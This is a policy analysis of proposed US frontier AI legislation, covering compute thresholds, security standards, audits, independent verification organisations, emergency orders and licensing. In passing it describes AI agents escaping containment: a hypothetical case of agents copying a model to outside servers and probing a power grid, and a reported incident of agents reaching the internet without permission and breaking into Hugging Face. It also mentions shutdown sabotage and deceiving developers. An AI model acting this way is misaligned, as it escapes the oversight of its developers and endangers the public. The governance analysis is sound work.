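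The training total also excludes inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can often get better results by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. For a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^15 operations, and a thousand such answers take about 10^18. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that more inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. He added that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might be unable to make good use of most of it.

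*Beyond Training* found that none of the existing threshold rules ties a duty to inference. Adding inference to the total would be awkward because the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests that a second, lower training threshold alongside 10^26 might help. It would cover more of the models that users can make more capable with extra inference, but also many that nobody uses this way.

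### A laboratory with little revenue

A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI in the past 36 months and earned $40 million would not be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. Its spending is above the $1 billion minimum, but its revenue is below the $50 million minimum. It would have no duty to publish a risk plan or hire an auditor, even if it had trained a model using well over 10^26 operations. Young companies can easily be in this position if investors pay for years of research before there is a product to sell, and so could a company that kept its best model for internal use.

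The threshold for very large companies has the same gap. A company with $12 billion in spending and $4 billion in revenue would count as large but not very large, so no IVO would assess it.

The revenue test makes some sense because it protects companies that can't afford lawyers and auditors. But a laboratory that has spent $3 billion can afford them, whether the money came from customers or investors. Spending is also more closely related to the danger, since it pays for chips and researchers. Removing the revenue condition would close the gap without affecting companies that spend less than $1 billion. Even then, the spending test could exempt some capable developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using a price they called optimistic and leaving out staff and experiments.

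A laboratory with too little revenue to be covered on its own can still be covered if its affiliates' revenue is counted. If the $3 billion laboratory belongs to a manufacturer with $20 billion in revenue, their combined revenue is far above $50 million. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate needs to be fixed. It refers to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the laboratory directly.

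### A threshold that can only rise

As training methods improve, a fixed amount of computation will produce more capable models. If improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that required 10^26 operations would require about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. After three years it would require about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

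The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary for AI Security, an official in the Department of Commerce, raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and choose levels that capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in efficiency into account. But more efficient training is a reason to lower the computation threshold. If the official found that the threshold missed dangerous models, Congress would have to amend the law to lower it.

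There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler note that computation gets cheaper, which brings smaller companies above the line, and that experience may show some covered models to be fairly harmless. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. A regulator with a small staff could hardly examine them all closely. But the FRONTIER Act's size test already excuses small companies, so that bill has less need than S. 2938 for a power to raise the computation threshold.

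Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs, which had grown about fourfold a year from 2010 to when Heim and Koessler wrote. A law meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon should lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient, unless defences improve enough to make such models less dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's stated criterion, catastrophic risk, fits this second purpose better than its power to move the threshold in only one direction does.

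Legislators may still prefer to let an agency only narrow a law's coverage, because this stops the agency from extending the law to companies that Congress meant to leave alone. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy may instead propose any new definition, broader or narrower, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. This keeps Congress in control, but Congress would have to act every time the technology made the definition obsolete.

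### Whether to regulate models or companies

Heim and Koessler defend using training computation as a first filter. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each of these links is imperfect, so they call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it to decide which developers must notify the government and evaluate their models, and then base most safety requirements on the results. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a contaminant concentration above a set level triggers a fuller risk assessment.

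The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against such thresholds in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real challenges but paid too little attention to what a threshold is for.

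Later developments support Hooker's point that thresholds quickly become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training computation as an example of a measure that went wrong, and recommends that any legal threshold for audits be open to change. It also accepts that imperfect measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Despite Hooker's objection, a law still needs something developers can measure before training. Capability tests can't meet that need, and Heim and Koessler add that a developer might adjust a model's score on a particular test to avoid regulation.

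An inaccurate threshold matters more when the models above it face stricter requirements. A developer would only have to do some extra paperwork for a needless notification, but it could lose a product to a needless pause. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend higher thresholds for stricter requirements, all else being equal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does the opposite, setting the lowest threshold in the American bills and halting training above it. Its supporters could answer that a low threshold leaves a margin for more efficient methods and that the pause would end once the new department had staff and rules. But the pause would also apply to many developers whose models pose little danger.

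*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. A large company's duties could then extend to its distilled models, its internal use and its experiments with longer inference, without anyone having to count computing operations. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the law by splitting work into smaller training runs.

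The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this approach, because a company must first cross the computation threshold. A law based on spending alone would cover a company that spent $12 billion but kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations, whereas under the Act that company would not be a frontier developer, however capable its models were.

Company-based rules work less well for newcomers. A small team that distilled a dangerous model for $20 million would fall below both the spending and computation thresholds. A capability test could cover its model, but the team might not run one unless the law required it, and the government might not know the model existed. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers of any size to report specified dangerous capabilities they find. This would cost most small companies little, but it would depend on developers looking for those capabilities and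 reporting them honestly.

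## Security standards, outside audits and emergency orders

The milder binding proposals in Congress would impose security rules, require outside audits or let the government stop a model in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do all three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill is listed as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

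### Three ways to write a security rule

A security standard can cover theft, tampering or escape. For example, legislators can write a rule against the theft of model weights in three ways.

Security standards can prescribe specific measures. A law might bar a developer from giving more than 50 employees access to a model's weights and require each of those employees to log in with a physical key. An inspector could check this in an afternoon. But attackers change their methods, so a company that follows every item on a five-year-old list may still be vulnerable to theft.

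Security standards can require a result, for example that ten professional hackers with six months and $1 million cannot obtain the model's weights. The developer then chooses its own methods, but somebody has to test whether they work. If a hired team tries to break in and fails, the developer has learned only that this team couldn't do it.

Lawmakers can instead require the company to write its own plan and follow it, as New York and Illinois do. Coglianese and Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that such rules suit industries where companies differ widely and regulators find results hard to measure. That describes frontier AI fairly well. However, a company can comply by writing and following an undemanding plan.

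Many advocacy groups dislike this last approach. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and to require independent audits.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, is the best-known attempt to define levels of protection. It describes five levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

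| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Attackers' budget, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

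The levels prescribe results, but RAND also listed measures that should roughly achieve each one, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems. In 2024 it thought developers could not yet reach level 5 and would need the government's help to do so. The attacker budgets are probably out of date, since AI agents can now do some of the work that attackers once had to hire people for. The levels also focus on theft, so a developer could reach a high one and still fail to contain its own models. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not have to take any weights out of the company to break into Hugging Face.

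No federal rule requires private developers to reach any of these levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation should manage risk but does not specify how much protection is enough. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies' computer systems to cover AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, but developers choose whether to take part, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* notes.

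### One model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has been in force for several years, and a developer large enough to need an independent verification organization (IVO) starts training a model in January. The company has already registered with the Department of Commerce and published a safety framework. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the company to follow this framework. The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, responds to incidents, and protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer.

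The FRONTIER Act therefore requires a plan but doesn't set a level of security. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. An ambitious Under Secretary might try to require protection equivalent to RAND's level 4, but a company could object that the Act requires it to describe its security and doesn't let officials set the level. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the company's reading some support, because it calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

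Once a year the company hires an outside auditor to check whether it has followed its framework. For example, if the company promised that two people would approve every access to the weights, the auditor checks whether that happened but does not judge whether two are enough. The auditor may see all the records it reasonably needs. The company may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

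In April, training ends and the company's engineers begin using the model. The company must now send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months. The IVO also covers internal use and, unlike the auditor, judges whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. It reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

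On 1 May the IVO reports that the company's monitoring software misses a third of what its agents do. The company has until 15 May to tell the IVO what it will do about this, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion. The company promises new software in the autumn, which the IVO calls inadequate on 22 May. The company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary by 31 May, but it keeps using the model.

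At noon on 10 June, staff discover that agents have copied the model to outside servers and are probing the control systems of an electricity grid. This is a critical safety incident, a term that covers unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain ways a model might deceive its developer. The company must report it to the Under Secretary by noon on 13 June. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

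The IVO must then decide whether there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also evade control, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a weapon. An attack on a power grid could easily qualify. If the IVO finds an imminent risk, it has at most 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

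The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination of the risk. Normally the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. On 14 June the Secretary orders the company to stop all internal use of the model. The table gives the latest dates for the steps after that order if the company waits until the last day to request a hearing and the Secretary issues a final order on 25 July.

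| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 June | The company requests an expedited hearing. |
| 24 July | The Secretary decides the case, after a hearing in which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. |
| 29 July | The provisional order would lapse, 45 days after it began, if no final order had replaced it. |
| 23 October | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding. |

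A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The company can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. It also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that the company trains in substantial part on the original's outputs. This prevents the company from evading the order by distilling the model into a new one.

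Courts have much less power over provisional orders. They may not review one until the Secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional claims. If no final order follows, the provisional order lapses, and the company has apparently lost up to 45 days of work without ordinary court review. The Secretary can't repeat the order on the same facts. But a Secretary who wanted to hurt a company just before a product launch would need only one order, because 45 days is a long time in this industry.

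Most breaches of the reporting, audit and IVO duties carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a company that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million. Defying an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue might be willing to pay that, since it takes in $100 million a day. However, anyone who wilfully violates an order also faces up to ten years in prison.

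### What the Act would have done in July

Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said that an incident like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Obernolte's office. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report its incident, because loss of control must be reported even if nobody is hurt. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, interprets the term to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment and recommends that Congress write that interpretation into the law.

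It is less clear when OpenAI would have had to report. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not understand what was happening until July. A regulator might argue that the deadline passed in early June. A company that watched its agents less closely would have had fewer facts and therefore a later deadline, so the reporting duty works only if another rule requires developers to monitor their agents.

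An emergency order would have been hard to justify. The agents obtained a limited amount of data, which is far short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that something much worse was about to happen. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wants to add language on containing models. This would address the July failure more directly than the existing clause on weights, which covers their modification or transfer but not what a model does while its weights stay in place.

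### How much risk is acceptable

IVOs would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, but the natural way to compare benefits and risk is to multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability.

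Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the company's safeguards are acceptable under the definition. Better monitoring that cost $1 billion and reduced the chance of disaster to 0.1 per cent would cut the expected loss by $90 billion, to $10 billion. Yet the company wouldn't need to add the monitoring, because its safeguards already meet the definition.

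American negligence law offers a stricter test. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Hand's formula would require the $1 billion of monitoring. The FRONTIER Act instead compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a more useful model is allowed to pose more danger. A model with benefits of $2 trillion could pass despite a 19 per cent chance of causing the same disaster.

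A company's customers and shareholders could also gain most of the $200 billion while other people suffer the disaster. The result depends on probabilities that nobody knows. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would approve the $200 billion model, while one that puts it at 3 per cent would calculate an expected loss of $300 billion and reject the model. Both could defend their estimates, and the developer can choose which IVO to use.

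The sponsors had a reason to consider benefits, because a fixed limit on risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, might ban a model that could prevent far more deaths than it risked. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard while letting verifiers improve their methods. Congress could keep both advantages by adding Hand's test to the definition, which would also require developers to take any precaution that clearly costs less than the harm it prevents.

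### Assessors whom the developer chooses

The developer chooses both its annual auditor and its IVO. The bill doesn't name any other source of funding for the IVO, so the developer would presumably pay it too. An assessor that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. The researchers left 240 randomly chosen factories under the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent inspectors repeated some of the measurements,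 and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories in that system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed.

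The result is a serious warning for the FRONTIER Act, because its assessors would depend on their clients even more. An auditor in Gujarat could find other factories to audit, but *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies would need an IVO. An IVO with two clients would lose half its business if one of them left. The rule against paying auditors by result doesn't help much, because the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

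The bill does contain some of the Gujarat reforms. The Under Secretary can order a second assessment to check the first, much as the inspectors in Gujarat repeated measurements. To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That exception is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which would make serious warnings harder to notice.

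Victims of a disaster could rarely sue a licensed IVO, because the bill allows only claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection makes losing the licence the main penalty for careless work, and disasters should be so rare that a careless IVO could operate for many years before anyone found out.

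The trial's findings apply well to the annual audit but less well to the IVO's judgment. A second inspector can measure a factory's emissions, and a second auditor can check a sample of the records to see whether two people approved each access to the weights. But no second assessor can measure the true probability of a catastrophe. If two IVOs disagree about it, the Under Secretary can tell that the question is hard but has no measurement to show which of them is right.

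Random assignment would also be less effective with three IVOs than with Gujarat's many auditors, and frequent changes would have a drawback because each new IVO needs time to understand a developer's systems. Congress could still have the Department of Commerce choose the IVO and collect the fee from the developer, so that the developer could no longer dismiss an IVO for a harsh report.

Even a flawed IVO might know more than the government does now. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment considers federal third-party evaluation a good way to build capacity quickly and to learn how companies use models internally. But the bill sets no date for it to begin. Developers don't have to hire an IVO until the Under Secretary has licensed a first IVO with room for clients, and the bill sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first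 licence.

### Between a bad report and a shutdown

In the example, the company knew from 22 May that its IVO considered its safeguards inadequate, but it could keep using the model until the Secretary intervened on 14 June. The bill penalises a developer that denies its IVO access, fails to respond to a report or misleads the government. It does not clearly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase appears in a list about licensing IVOs and may apply only to them.

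Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems the most important fix to the bill. If a private IVO could issue binding orders, a developer might challenge them as an improper transfer of government power. Instead, the Under Secretary could review the IVO's recommendations and order the developer to carry out the justified ones, with a daily fine for delay. Many problems would then never reach the point where shutting down a model is the only remedy.

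The government may also struggle to find out what happened in an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an incident report needs little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary cannot subpoena witnesses or documents. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence after a crash. The criticism is slightly overstated for the largest developers, because the Under Secretary can order a new assessment after an incident and the IVO is entitled to unredacted records. Nothing similar exists for smaller frontier developers, which also have no IVO to refer their cases to the Secretary.

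Employees could fill some of these gaps, because the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. But *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft, so an employee who reports an incident may lose their job. The bill also provides no money for the Under Secretary's work, apart from fees to cover the cost of registration.

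Even a well-informed government would depend on the Secretary of Commerce to act. The Secretary's emergency orders would be the only way any part of the federal government, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If another agency tried, its action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. Yet the Secretary would have no duty to act, even after a referral from an IVO.

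The Department of Commerce has used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a statement by lawmakers in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could no longer do this if imminent catastrophic risk were a substantial part of their reason. They could still use export controls for other national security reasons, which would give them an incentive to describe a danger as less than imminent. A court would then have to determine their real motive.

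A good argument for a single procedure is that the hearing, the written finding and the time limits would protect nobody if the Pentagon could ban the same model without them. But Congress could make every agency follow the procedure without letting one Secretary alone decide when to use it. It could, for instance, require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and let the President issue an order under the same rules if the Secretary refused.

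### Rival bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Companies that sell access to the most expensive AI systems would have to be able to stop them, cut off users and shut them down. The department could order any of these steps after an incident such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, and the penalty for defying an order is twice as high, at up to $20 million a day. But the department must first find that an incident has occurred, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before any harm. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the July break-in that its sponsors cite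 as a reason for it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. If Congress passed both bills as written, they would probably conflict, because the FRONTIER Act recognises other emergency powers only if they expressly refer to its own.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 3 September, is much milder. It would direct NIST to publish standards and guidelines for organisations on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams reports that these would be voluntary, so the bill alone would not have obliged OpenAI to change anything. The guidelines would still be useful, because auditors need something to compare a company's practices with, and the FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how they use widely accepted standards.

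Senate negotiators have considered a stronger draft law that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A company that followed a weak safety plan perfectly would pass a compliance audit but could still breach this duty. But developers might not know which precautions count as reasonable until a court or regulator had decided a case.

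### Trahan's revision and self-improving AI

The FRONTIER Act also barely addresses AI that builds better AI. A developer must report on the catastrophic risks of internal use, but this requirement covers a model that designs its own successor only if the developer sees a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The developer might see no such risk at first, even if its staff were gradually losing the ability to check the model's work.

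Trahan is now revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand safety incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and change the bill's effect on state law. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate House bill from George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research without people. Government evaluators could ask developers how much of this research they complete without human review and how they arrived at the figure, MeriTalk reports. Harrigan's office says taking part would remain voluntary.

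Trahan's version could require similar disclosures and have auditors check them. The share of work that no person reviews would be a useful figure because it directly measures a loss of oversight and a company can track it from month to month. The Under Secretary would have to define "human review" before the figures could be usefully compared between companies, because one developer might count an engineer's brief glance at a thousand lines of code, while another might count only a line-by-line check.

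## Licensing AI developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may train and release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce orders it to stop. A licensing law makes these activities unlawful until an authority approves them. An understaffed agency would fail to stop dangerous models under the FRONTIER Act and would delay safe ones under a licensing law.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article on four ways to regulate AI, distinguishes licensing from registration by how much work the government does. A registration office mostly files forms, while a licensing authority reviews and deliberates before it decides. A simple way to tell similar rules apart is to ask whether a developer may proceed if the authority never replies.

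| Rule | What the developer must do | Can it release the model if the authority never replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the authority who it is and what it is building | Yes |
| Mandatory testing | Submit the model and supply what the testers ask for | Yes |
| Certification | Nothing, unless it wants official confirmation that the model meets a standard | Yes, but without the certificate |
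| Licence | Apply and wait for approval | No |

Some approvals are licences by the definition used here, even though US law calls them something else. Pesticides need "registration", which the Environmental Protection Agency grants only after weighing each product's costs and benefits. Aircraft designs need "certification", and an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified type.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would create a limited form of licensing. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but they could deploy it without approval if the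 government missed its deadline.

### The company, the training run or the release

A government can license AI companies much as it charters banks. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed this in her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October 2026 but has not introduced as a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each charter would need reapproval every ten years.

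Licensing a company lets officials examine its board, its safety staff and everything else it does, but they learn little about a model it builds seven years later. Revoking the licence would also close the whole business, a penalty so severe that officials might never use it. Jayapal's framework would separately require federal approval of high-risk systems before release.

A licence required before a training run comes early enough to guard against theft of the model and dangerous internal use. Guha and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who argued that such a licence may be necessary and could depend on protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. The authority can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can judge only the developer's plans and security.

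A release licence lets the authority test the finished model. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) combines the last two licences in a design based on aircraft certification. Before training a model above a large compute threshold, a developer would give the regulator a timeline and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will grow, and the regulator would verify the developer's safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it.

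Under this design, developers learn early what they will have to prove, but the regulator writes the requirements before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Salvador recommends estimating the model's capabilities at checkpoints during training. These estimates would help if capabilities grow steadily, but less if they jump near the end.

### From licensing to mandatory testing

Licensing attracted wide attention in Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended it in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies to deploy "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and AI for high-risk situations. Companies would have to test their models before deployment, manage the models' risks, report harmful incidents and accept audits by the body.

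Two more proposals, neither of which Congress enacted, followed in April 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have required permits from a new federal agency for the riskiest systems. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower plan in a letter to their colleagues. Developers would need a licence to release a frontier model, and the review would cover only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

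Since then, some early supporters of licensing have moved towards milder rules. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938, requires testing instead of a licence. Salvador lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who had publicly supported approval before release, but in 2026 Anthropic privately shared a milder draft bill with members of Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

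Anthropic's draft differs from licensing mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A licence applicant must show that its model is safe enough, while under the draft the government must show that the model is dangerous. The side with the burden loses when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for frontier models.

### Testing without a pass mark

S. 2938, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy needs for the program, which may include their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a covered system without meeting these duties would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum fine, and the minimum is the same for every company, so a start-up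 with $30 million could be bankrupt within a month.

The Department would test each system partly by trying to get round its safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those it expects attackers to use. The developer would then receive a report on the risks. S. 2938 makes this testing mandatory but doesn't require a passing result, so it doesn't create a licence. A developer whose model did badly on every test could still release it, provided the developer had taken part and supplied the requested material.

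In practice, the Department might be able to use the programme as a licensing scheme. The bill doesn't define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing a test, so a Secretary who disliked a model could keep requesting documents, and a developer that released it anyway would risk the daily fine. The developer could reply that it had supplied everything requested and wasn't to blame for the Department's delays. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, calls the programme "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money, which makes slow testing more likely.

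The bill points towards a stricter system, though licensing would need another act of Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The Department would have about nine months of testing to draw on if it took the full 90 days allowed to set up the programme. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It must propose automatic monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing, and any new office, agency or funding that oversight would need. The programme must also develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

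Collecting evidence before designing a licence is sensible, but the bill's definitions would make the evidence hard to use. The Department must estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any case of an AI system behaving contrary to its operators' instructions. Every current chatbot does this sometimes, so a licensing test based on that definition would fail them all. The definition also includes significant damage to healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test can measure. Before using the results to support a licence, the Department would have to separate trivial failures to follow instructions from those that could cause a disaster.

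Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### What regulators can measure

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors as precedents. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Salvador recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse one. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as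 well as safety. The American AI Security Act would give the government a deadline similar to the original 60 days.

The FDA can measure how often a drug harms people. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such death. The trial's results also apply to later patients if they resemble those in the trial.

Tests of AI models are much less conclusive. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs involved unauthorised access to real systems, so a regulator who examined 3,000 runs at random would have had an 88 per cent chance of missing all six. Even if a model responded safely to every randomly chosen request, that wouldn't show it is safe with someone who spends weeks looking for a request that gets past its safeguards.

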